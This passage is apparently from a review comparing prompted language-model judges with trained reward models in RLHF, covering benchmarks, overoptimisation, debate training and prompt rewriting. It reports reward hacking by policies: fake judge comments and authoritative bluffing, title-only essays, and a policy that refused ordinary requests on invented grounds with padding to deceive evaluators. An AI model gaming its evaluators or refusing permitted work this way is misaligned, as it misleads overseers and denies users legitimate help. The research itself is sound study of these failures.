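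The gain also depended on which model's answers the judge was trained on. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained the judge on answers from a model other than the policy, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B, the policy reached only 41.1% or 40.4%, slightly below the 41.9% it reached with a judge that was only prompted. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge barely improved even when it was trained on the policy's own answers. Its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 56.9%, and the policy trained with it did slightly worse.

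Mathematics has right answers, so testing on it can't show how a judge and a reward model compare on the qualities that alignment mostly concerns. For general chat, Whitehouse and colleagues used 1,000 real user requests and let Qwen3 1.7B judge its own answers. In the earlier *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model also judged its own answers, then trained on the resulting preference pairs and repeated the cycle.

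In the Meta test, a tiny model prompted to judge itself was competitive with two reward models nearly five times its size. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, rose from 37.5% to 43.9% with self-judging, compared with 43.0% under Skywork V2 and 38.0% under Athene. Self-judging also did best on difficult requests from another benchmark, Arena-Hard (8.5%, against 6.0% and 4.3%), while Athene was slightly ahead on creative writing, at 15.8% to 14.7%.

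The judge did this by comparing answers with one another. With eight answers to each request, comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 judgements, while a reward model needs eight scores. When the same judge rated answers one at a time, the AlpacaEval figure dropped to 40.1%, below that of Skywork V2. Ratings had seemed to work better than comparisons for Lee and colleagues' extra-small judge, so neither format is reliably better for small judges.

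The results may also be biased because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the winners. A policy trained to score well with one prompted language model may have an advantage when another one grades it. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using human evaluators.

### One policy, several labellers

A prompted judge and a reward model can also be compared purely as labellers of training data for DPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled two answers per request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had each labeller score them. For each labeller, they then trained the same model on the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps.

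The prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored responses in three ways. It gave one overall score from 0 to 100, rated four fixed qualities such as truthfulness, or scored each item on a checklist written for that request. The checklist version also ran small programs for items that code can verify, such as whether a word appears.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same training settings to test generative reward models that write a rubric before their verdict. The last three rows of the table come from this paper.

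| Labeller | Format rules all met (IFEval) | Requirements met (InFoBench) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B, reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B, reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, one overall score | 68.9 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
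| 72B judge, checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| RubricRM | not reported | not reported | 52.9 | 41.3 |
| RightDiff 4B | not reported | not reported | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| RightDiff 8B | not reported | not reported | 56.4 | 42.5 |

The Skywork reward model easily beats the judge's single overall score on three of the four tests. When the same judge uses a checklist, the reward model wins on general chat but loses on explicit requirements. A single comparison could therefore favour either method. The three rows for the 72B judge use the same model, policy and requests, but differ by up to eight points depending on what the researchers asked the judge to score.

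One of Viswanathan and colleagues' examples shows why training on the judge's overall score helped so little. A user asked for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. One answer was a correct translation, and the other was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both an overall score of 100. With the checklist, which asked whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The Skywork reward model also separated them, with scores of 25.5 and 0, but it gave 33.1 and 8.0 to two equally good sentences written in response to a request to use the word "dense".

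The programs account for only part of the checklist's benefit. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to a request one at a time, the policy trained with the full checklist satisfied all of them 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.8% without the programs and 70.3% for the policy trained with the single-score judge. However, the checklist is not a suitable safety method. On the safety pairs of the original RewardBench, an older test of reward models, checklist scores picked the better answer 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

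Chen and colleagues say the single-score judge in their comparison was GPT-4o. But their figures for that judge, and for the other four labellers that Viswanathan and colleagues had already tested, match the earlier figures to the decimal. Viswanathan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, so the GPT-4o label is probably a mistake and the comparison provides no evidence about GPT-4o.

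RightDiff is a hybrid of the two approaches. It lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or not, writes a rubric from the material ones, applies it to both answers and chooses between them. Length and decoration count as immaterial unless the request asks for them. RightDiff uses Qwen3 models trained for this task on preference pairs from four public collections, including Skywork's. During reinforcement learning, wrong verdicts received no reward, while the reward for correct verdicts increased with how well the stated differences matched a reference list.

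The second condition seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, accuracy on the original RewardBench rose slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%, but the share of correct verdicts reached without the right evidence rose from 11.5% to 21.6%. With the full reward, that share fell to 5.1%. They didn't train a policy with the verdict-only judge, so the effect on the final model is unknown.

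RightDiff 8B produced the best policy in the table, but its lead over Skywork is about one point on each of the two chat tests. The scores have no error margins, and the two sets of results come from different teams' training runs. The result suggests that a smaller model can match a 27-billion-parameter reward model as a labeller if it has learned to explain how two answers differ. It doesn't support prompting over training, because RightDiff needed training on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

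### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers could skip such training runs if a scorer's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to test this. It has 1,865 requests, about 70% of them from real users and previously unpublished. Most requests come with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing picks the good one 25% of the time.

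Five of its six parts work this way. They cover factual errors, precise instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), mathematics, safety (when to comply and when to refuse) and focus (whether an answer stays on topic). The sixth part, ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer should rank every correct colour above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green.

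| Scorer | Average | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 8B, reward model | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Skywork 27B, reward model | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 | 93.2 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

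An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored higher than the best prompted judges of mid-2025, even though the researchers tried two prompts for each judge and kept the better result. Its lead came mostly from focus, safety and facts, while Gemini was far better at mathematics. On safety, the reward model could learn a refusal policy from its labels, whereas a judge needs the policy written in its prompt.

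Newer judges have closed the gap, scoring up to 85.8% in Lail and Markham's tests. But scores from different papers don't always cover the same questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the ties and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases to develop its judging instructions.

How well such a score predicts results depends on how a developer uses the scorer. *RewardBench 2* first tests best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes several answers and the scorer picks one. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, the relation nearly disappeared. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 policy with each of 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests of general ability. Reward models that were well matched to the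 policy all produced about the same average, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored well on the benchmark but often failed to improve the Tulu policy. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. A reward model trained on one collection of requests also did much worse when the policy trained on a different one.

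This finding complicates the Meta comparison. Skywork V2 led RewardBench 2 but hardly improved the Qwen policy, and Whitehouse and colleagues take this as a sign that scalar rewards are limiting. But Skywork V2 comes from the Llama family, so a mismatch with the policy may explain some of its poor result. The problem doesn't arise in every kind of training. In the DPO trials, the older Skywork model, built on Google's Gemma, labelled pairs for a Qwen policy and still produced one of the best chat models.

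The original RewardBench was a worse guide to training. Frick, Li and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Viswanathan and colleagues' trials fit this pattern. Both of their reward models did much better than the checklist scores on RewardBench's safety and reasoning pairs, but produced policies that followed instructions less well.

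An accurate scorer can still train a model poorly, for at least two reasons. First, a benchmark checks only which answer gets the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that ranked every answer correctly but scored them all nearly the same would be perfect on the benchmark and give the policy very little to learn from. Second, a scorer's accuracy varies with which model wrote the answers, and a benchmark's answers come from a mixture of models other than the one being trained.

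Whitehouse and colleagues' results suggest that a judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers is a better predictor of the trained policy's performance, at least for prompted and trained judges. Their three main judges were right 56.6%, 70.3% and 81.1% of the time on those answers, and the policies trained with them scored 38.8%, 41.9% and 43.4% on mathematics, respectively. The comparison covers only three judges, all of them Qwen3 models. Still, a developer choosing between a judge and a reward model would probably learn more from testing both on the policy's own answers than from their leaderboard rankings.

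## What happens when a model is trained hard against each?

A scorer can become less accurate on the policy's own answers as training goes on. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the scorer overrates. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. It can happen with both reward models and prompted judges.

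### Why selection finds errors

Suppose that a score is an answer's true quality plus a random error. If a developer samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is probably better than average, but its error is probably also in its favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of a high score is real when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

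expected quality above average = (score above average) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

Here V_q is the variance of quality and V_e is the variance of the error. If V_q is 1 and V_e is 0.25, an answer that scores 2 points above the mean is, on average, only 1.6 points above the mean in quality, and the other 0.4 points are error.

Random error of this kind exaggerates an improvement but can't reverse it, since expected quality still rises with the score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy moves away from the answers the scorer learned from. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model has learned to favour length. The policy at first improves by writing fuller answers, but later its answers become longer than any in the preference data, and the score keeps rising without any gain in quality.

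### Where the true score peaks

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take more human judgements than researchers can usually afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and used the gold-standard model to check whether the answers had really improved.

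They measured how far a policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. In best-of-n sampling, where the small reward model picks one of n answers, the gold-standard score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

The constant a is the initial improvement per unit of distance, and b determines how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score is 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, and falls to zero at d = 10. The small reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell when the policy has passed the peak.

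These values only illustrate the shape of the curve. The divergence for best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per request. The largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, so the larger run tested its predictions beyond that range.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b·log d). Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe with one method may not be with the other. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance.

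In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty protected against over-optimization no better than stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold-standard score at a given KL distance from the initial model. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats this kind of experiment with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula also includes the amount of preference data and accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

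Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, which train the policy through its implicit reward. With GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard, win rates followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

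### Staleness

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the true score to staleness, the growing mismatch between the policy's current answers and those on which the reward model was trained. Developers can reduce staleness by retraining the reward model in rounds. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula implies a true score b·d·log k higher than a single round would give. With a = 1, b = 0.1 and d = 10, a single round would give 7.7 and four rounds about 9.1. They derived this gain but did not test it, and they assumed that a and b stay the same in every round. Retraining also does not reduce the random error that the policy would select for even without staleness.

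*EvoRS* (2026) points out that accuracy on a fixed test set won't show whether a reward model has gone stale, because the model might still rank good answers above terrible ones after the policy has stopped writing terrible ones.

Direct scoring avoids staleness, but the judge's weights and prompt also stay fixed during training. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, the policy can start producing such answers at any point in the run, and the judge will give them the same mistaken reward each time.

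### Prompted judges under pressure

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) directly tested long training against a prompted judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, judged a stronger policy's solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The policy's reward was the share of eight sampled verdicts that accepted its final answer. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

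The policy's accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6% and then fell, while its reward continued to rise. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the correctness of the answers. The policy had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and add comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

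When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at once instead of one, the policy exploited the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Comparisons had worked better than separate ratings for Whitehouse and colleagues' small judge, so a format that helps in one training run can be easier to exploit in another.

A stronger judge with a carefully written prompt can also fail. In *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write essays, using a prompted Qwen2.5 judge that followed an expert's scoring guide. With the 72-billion-parameter judge, the policy often wrote only a title and still scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Two repeats with the same random seed also failed. With the 32-billion-parameter judge and the same guide, the policy improved greatly, so a larger judge isn't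 always harder to exploit.

These experiments show that policies overoptimise against prompted judges as they do against reward models. They can't show which is more robust, because none of them trains the same policy for the same time against a prompted judge and a conventional reward model of equal size.

### When the policy deceives the gold standard

A gold-standard experiment works only if the policy can't also fool the gold-standard judge. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for more capable ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which policies of only 8 billion parameters fooled the gold-standard judge.

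Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as their gold-standard judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models of several sizes to reproduce its scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others were also trained to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The Qwen3 judges then provided the reward for three small policies, which were trained for up to 1,200 steps.

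Tuning greatly increased agreement with the gold standard. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 41.7 before tuning and 87.8 after. For judges that compared two answers, Liu and colleagues report accuracy instead. Without reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model chose the same answer as the gold standard 79.8% of the time before tuning and 90.0% after. With reasoning, tuning raised its accuracy from 85.0% to 94.8%.

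Agreement didn't predict what happened to the policies, though. The table covers the judges that scored one answer at a time.

| Tuned judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policy's score from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, brief imitated reasoning | 79.9 | Overoptimised |
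| 8B, medium imitated reasoning | 86.0 | Better than brief, worse than long |
| 4B, long imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while the gold-standard judge scored them lower and lower. A larger judge raised the peak gold-standard score and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge didn't prevent it either, nor did a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

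With the judges that reasoned at length, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policy was deceiving its evaluators by refusing ordinary requests on invented grounds and adding text to make the refusals look correct. They found this strategy throughout more than 100 examples from the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding the strategy even after they rewrote the judge's prompt to target it.

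The deception also worked on a different evaluator. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers with a fixed baseline, the same policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but it scored only 39.1% on the harder requests. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, nearly matching OpenAI's o3. The policies based on Qwen models scored lower, so the strategy doesn't transfer to every starting model. Still, a good result from a language model evaluator is weak evidence about a policy trained with a similar judge unless someone also reads the answers.

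Deception probably succeeded because the judge learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. It may have copied the weaknesses in that reasoning too, so an answer that fooled one judge would tend to fool both. When a judge had learned only to match scores, it made different errors, and exploiting them lowered the gold-standard score. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the result for the 8-billion-parameter judge that learned to reason without imitation, since policies trained against it overoptimised in the ordinary way.

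The table compares trained judges that reason at length with trained judges that reason little or not at all. All of them learned from the gold standard's scores, so the comparison can't show whether prompting or training makes a better scorer. Liu and colleagues ran one test with an untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned before scoring. Its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the gold-standard judge's scores showed only limited improvement. The Qwen3 model was small, and the test didn't include a conventional reward model for comparison.

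### Giving the judge an opponent

Developers can make a scorer harder to exploit by averaging several reward models, updating the reward with expert feedback, or sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues tried debate, in which a second player argues against the policy's answer before the judge decides.

The same model acts as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The solver writes a solution, the critic argues that it is wrong, and the judge then sees both texts. If six of the judge's eight verdicts accept the solution, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Training improves the model in both roles, so the critic can learn to expose new tricks as the solver develops them.

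Debate raised peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers themselves. It also made training more stable, which matters more in practice. Accuracy stayed near its peak through many more steps, and the judge's verdicts remained informative. Without correct answers to check against, a developer can't tell when to stop an ordinary run, and stopping late does less harm if accuracy doesn't collapse.

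Some of the stability could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower training can't easily explain the higher peak. The solver's late answers also lacked the tricks that had filled the ordinary run, though the solver still relied on mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

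The critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, but they leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented errors and quotations. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy to nearly that of the standard judge in a two-part debate.

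They also prompted players to mislead the judge. With the standard judge, a solver told to give wrong answers soon stopped following the instruction, because correct solutions earned more reward. The result is encouraging but limited, since training can override an instruction more easily than a tendency that earlier training has built into a model.

All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a critic can point to a specific false step. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge may have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when a question has no agreed answer. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues that used debate on easier mathematics problems and found that accuracy improved, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

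### Rewriting the judge's prompt during training

When someone finds an exploit in a prompted judge, a developer can respond by changing the prompt. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes criteria with loopholes, which developers need to rewrite, from missing criteria, which they need to add.

Kim and colleagues automated these changes in a method called Meta Policy Optimization. A second language model periodically reads samples of the policy's answers, their scores and the current scoring prompt. It checks the scoring for mistakes, proposes new or more detailed criteria, and merges the proposals into one prompt for the judge. In the essay experiment it did this every ten batches, about 40 times.

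GPT-4o then compared essays written by the trained policies. The table gives each policy's Elo rating, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

| Scoring prompt | 32B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten during training | 1168 | 1244 |
| Fixed, basic | 984 | 1111 |
| Fixed, written by experts | 1084 | 706 |
| Fixed, refined beforehand with GPT-4o | 970 | 1050 |
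| No training | 794 | 889 |

Training against the expert prompt with the 72-billion-parameter judge left the policy far worse than before, because it produced essays that consisted only of a title. The policy trained with changing prompts also produced title-only essays at times, as well as answers in Chinese and very short answers, but the rewriting model detected these and changed the criteria. With the larger judge, this policy scored 1064, compared with 1003 for one trained with a prompt that researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs.

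On a test of ethical reasoning about everyday situations, the policy trained with a changing prompt agreed with the online community's verdict 68.6% of the time, against 63.8% for one trained with the basic fixed prompt. Other people's verdicts may differ from that community's, so the result shows only closer agreement with the community. On summaries of legislation, GPT-4o rated the policy trained with a prompt that GPT-4o had refined higher, at 1149 to 1079. The changing prompt did better on overlap with human-written summaries, so GPT-4o may have favoured standards it had helped to write.

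These results come from a very small policy and mostly from one evaluator. The judge's scores during training are also hard to interpret because the rewriting model often adds criteria and raises the maximum score, so a rising total can mean better essays or just a higher maximum. Dividing by the maximum doesn't fully solve this, since the same essays scored lower under later, stricter prompts.

Developers can also try to repair a prompt before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this with rubrics. It also describes another method, Rubric Dropout, which randomly omits some criteria at each training step so that the policy can't adapt to a fixed list.

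Rewriting a judge's prompt fixes only the exploits that the rewriting model can recognise and the judge can then detect. It is easy to notice when a policy submits a title in place of an essay. But Liu and colleagues knew what their deceptive policy was doing when they rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt, and the judge still failed to catch the deception.

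## Which can take on a new value?

A community can change its standard while still asking the same kinds of questions. Suppose a group of amateur writers post short stories online for criticism. Their assistant learned from general users' preferences, so it softens its verdicts, and the group decides to rank frankness above tact. Members typically ask whether a story is ready to send to a magazine. A tactful answer praises the dialogue and suggests another look at the ending. A frank answer is that the story isn't ready, because the ending depends on a coincidence and the first two pages could be cut. Both answers are accurate, and the new standard changes only which one is labelled as better.

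### Two routes to a frank assistant

With direct scoring, the developer adds a sentence to the judge's prompt, such as an instruction to prefer the more frank answer even when it is less tactful. The scores change at the next training step, without any new labelling.

With a conventional reward model, members have to compare pairs of answers, and the developer has to retrain the model on their labels. Suppose the old reward model scores the tactful answer one point higher than the frank one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that 27% of people would choose the frank answer. If 70% of the members prefer the frank answer, retraining has to put it 0.85 points ahead, a shift of 1.85 points. Retraining also has to leave the scores unchanged wherever the members agree with everyone else.

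A thousand comparisons of frank and tactful critiques might be enough to teach a reward model to prefer frankness, since Puri and Prakash reversed a preference with that many pairs that all drew the same contrast. But frank answers also tend to be shorter and more confident, and the model could learn to favour those features instead unless the developer matches the critiques in each pair for length and confidence.

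The added sentence leaves open whether frankness always comes before tact or only has more weight, and the labels can settle this. Suppose members rate two critiques from 0 to 5 on each quality. A brutal one gets 5 for frankness and 0 for tact, and a milder one gets 4 for both. If frankness always comes first, the brutal critique wins. If frankness only has more weight, for example 0.6 against 0.4, the milder critique wins by 4.0 to 3.0. A few labelled pairs of this kind would show which reading the members meant, and the developer could then write it into the prompt.

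### Where prompting should fail

Language models have learned the concept of frankness and can name it, since their pretraining text is full of blunt reviews and advice on giving honest criticism. A prompt should therefore be able to convey this value.

Getting a judge to weigh a familiar value differently should be harder. A judge trained to be polite may recognise frankness easily and still give it too little weight. A prompt should then only partly work, and most of the errors should favour the judge's old standard.

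A taste that barely appears in the pretraining text should be the hardest to teach. For example, the writers may have come to like a certain kind of ending, which they recognise at once but describe in contradictory ways. No sentence identifies it, and the model may not represent it at all, which is the limit that Young's ρ measures. Examples should work better than a prompt here because nobody has to describe the taste. A reward model may still need many of them, since it starts from the same kind of pretraining as a judge.

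### Reward models that read principles

Some reward models combine the two approaches. They take a written standard as input along with the request and the answer, so a developer can train them once and then edit the standard when the value changes.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *SALMON*. They had a fine-tuned Llama 2 model compare pairs of answers under one principle at a time. They then built training examples that each listed several principles, some reversed, and labelled each example according to the principle that had produced the strongest preference. The reward model learned from these examples to score the same answer differently under different principles.

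That labelling rule would cause trouble for the writers because it settles conflicts by how clear-cut each comparison is, regardless of how important each value is. If the judge strongly preferred the tactful answer on tact and only slightly preferred the frank one on frankness, an example listing both principles would favour the tactful answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the reward model on Anthropic's human comparisons. With principles about helpfulness, it matched people's judgements on 72.1% of the helpfulness pairs and 64.1% of the harmlessness pairs. With principles about safety, the figures were 59.2% and 71.2%. An ordinary reward model from the same project, which was given no principles, scored 71.8% and 70.3%. The principles clearly changed the standard, but compared with the ordinary model, each set raised accuracy on its own quality by less than a point and lowered it on the other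 by 6 to 13 points.

A simple prohibition had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues added a sentence of self-praise to answers in the helpfulness pairs to mislead the reward model. Its accuracy fell to 17.3% with the helpfulness principles, but was 89.8% with principles that included one telling the assistant not to comment on its own response. A written rule works very well when a violation is that easy to spot, but the reward model was probably detecting the forbidden sentence more than judging the rest of the answer, since the same principles gave only 69.8% accuracy on the unaltered pairs.

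In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested their reward model on principles it had not seen. They wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of an answer, using 150 for training and 50 for the test. They trained Qwen3 8B with reinforcement learning to reason about a principle, then score and rank a list of answers. Four large language models supplied the reference rankings. Two people checked each ranking in the test set, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted. The table shows how often each scorer ordered a pair of answers correctly.

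| Scorer | Type | Accuracy on unseen principles |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | Conventional reward model | 63.0% |
| GRM 3B | Conventional reward model | 64.8% |
| FsfairX | Conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Prompted judge | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted judge | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Prompted judge | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 82.5% |
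| RewardAnything 8B | Trained to read principles | 81.9% |

Training raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 71.3% to 81.9%, about level with GPT-4.1. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy was only 67.4%, so the model was using the text of the principles. Training the model just to imitate the reference evaluations gave 62.3%, which is worse than no training. The trained model scored 73.9% when used without written reasoning.

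FsfairX did as well as the prompted Qwen3 8B, although nobody had trained it to follow principles. The answers came from ten language models and were all meant to follow the principle, and the stronger models' answers probably ranked high under most principles. A scorer of general quality can therefore do much better than chance on this test. The reference rankings may also inflate some judges' scores, because GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three of the four models that produced them.

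The unseen principles were new to the reward model, but they describe ordinary qualities, such as an encouraging tone or language without jargon, that any large language model has encountered many times. The result supports the prediction for values that a model can name, but it does not show whether the prediction holds in harder cases.

Yu and colleagues also trained a policy on a new standard. They wrote one safety principle, under which the policy should refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, and refuse harmless requests less often. After training on 2,000 prompts without preference labels, the policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original model and gave more constructive refusals of harmful ones. It also did better than a policy trained with a Skywork reward model. But the Skywork model had not been trained on this standard, and nobody collected preference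 pairs to retrain it. A retrained reward model might have done as well as the written principle.

### Standards that conflict with the judge's leaning

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested Qwen3 judges of several sizes and separated principles that agree with a judge's usual preferences from those that oppose them, which *RewardAnything* had not done. The judges could favour either answer in a pair, depending on the explicit criterion they were given, but they were considerably less accurate when it favoured the answer that the crowd had liked less. The paper attributes the gap to the models' alignment training, which seems to have taught them the crowd's average preferences.

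These errors lean towards the old standard, as predicted, and overall accuracy can hide them. If the writers agree with general users on 70% of pairs, a judge that is right on 95% of those pairs and half of the others would score 81.5% overall, even though it did no better than chance where the new value made a difference. The writers would learn more by labelling a small set of pairs on which they expect to disagree with general users.

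Some tests of principle-following can't reveal this problem. *RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, whose 487 examples use human labels for faults such as repetition, irrelevant information or a reply in the wrong language. The test includes only labels on which three annotators agreed, which makes it more trustworthy than a test labelled by language models. But almost any judge already penalises these faults, so a judge could do well on the test and still fail to apply a standard that most people would reject.

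A developer may also describe each value correctly but forget to say how to weigh them against each other. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested six open judges, with reasoning switched off, on 1,345 pairs of answers where the rubric did not determine a winner because each answer was better on some criteria. The judges were right on every control case, in which one answer was at least as good on all criteria or the two were equal. On the conflicts, they picked a winner that the rubric didn't support in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the judge. In 577 of these cases, the judge picked the same answer when the two swapped places. All of those picks went to the answer that won on more criteria, although the test had explicitly excluded deciding by that rule.

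Such a rule could defeat the writers' purpose. If their rubric lists frankness, tact and encouragement, the tactful answer wins by two criteria to one, even though the members care most about frankness. The developer would have to state the weights, or say that frankness takes priority unless a critique becomes insulting. Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules gave better results. Using a reasoning model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem, since *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* reports that a frontier reasoning judge still left out the premises behind its trade-offs when the rubric didn't specify them.

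Members may disagree about what even a single word means, such as whether "this story bored me" is frank or just rude. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a judge has to settle on one interpretation to apply an ambiguous criterion, and gives the example of a political bias rubric under which a model must flag answers "invalidating the user's viewpoint". Labels from many members would preserve the disagreement as a 70–30 or 50–50 split, which a reward model can learn as a small difference in score. A prompted judge may instead give a confident verdict, and whether it should make that choice for the members is a separate question of legitimacy.

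Evidence about actual communities is scarce. Kim and colleagues' revised prompts brought a policy somewhat closer to an online community's moral verdicts, so a prompt can convey some of a community's standard. But they had no reward model trained on the community's own verdicts for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the standard the prompt left out.

### A taste that is easier to show than to state

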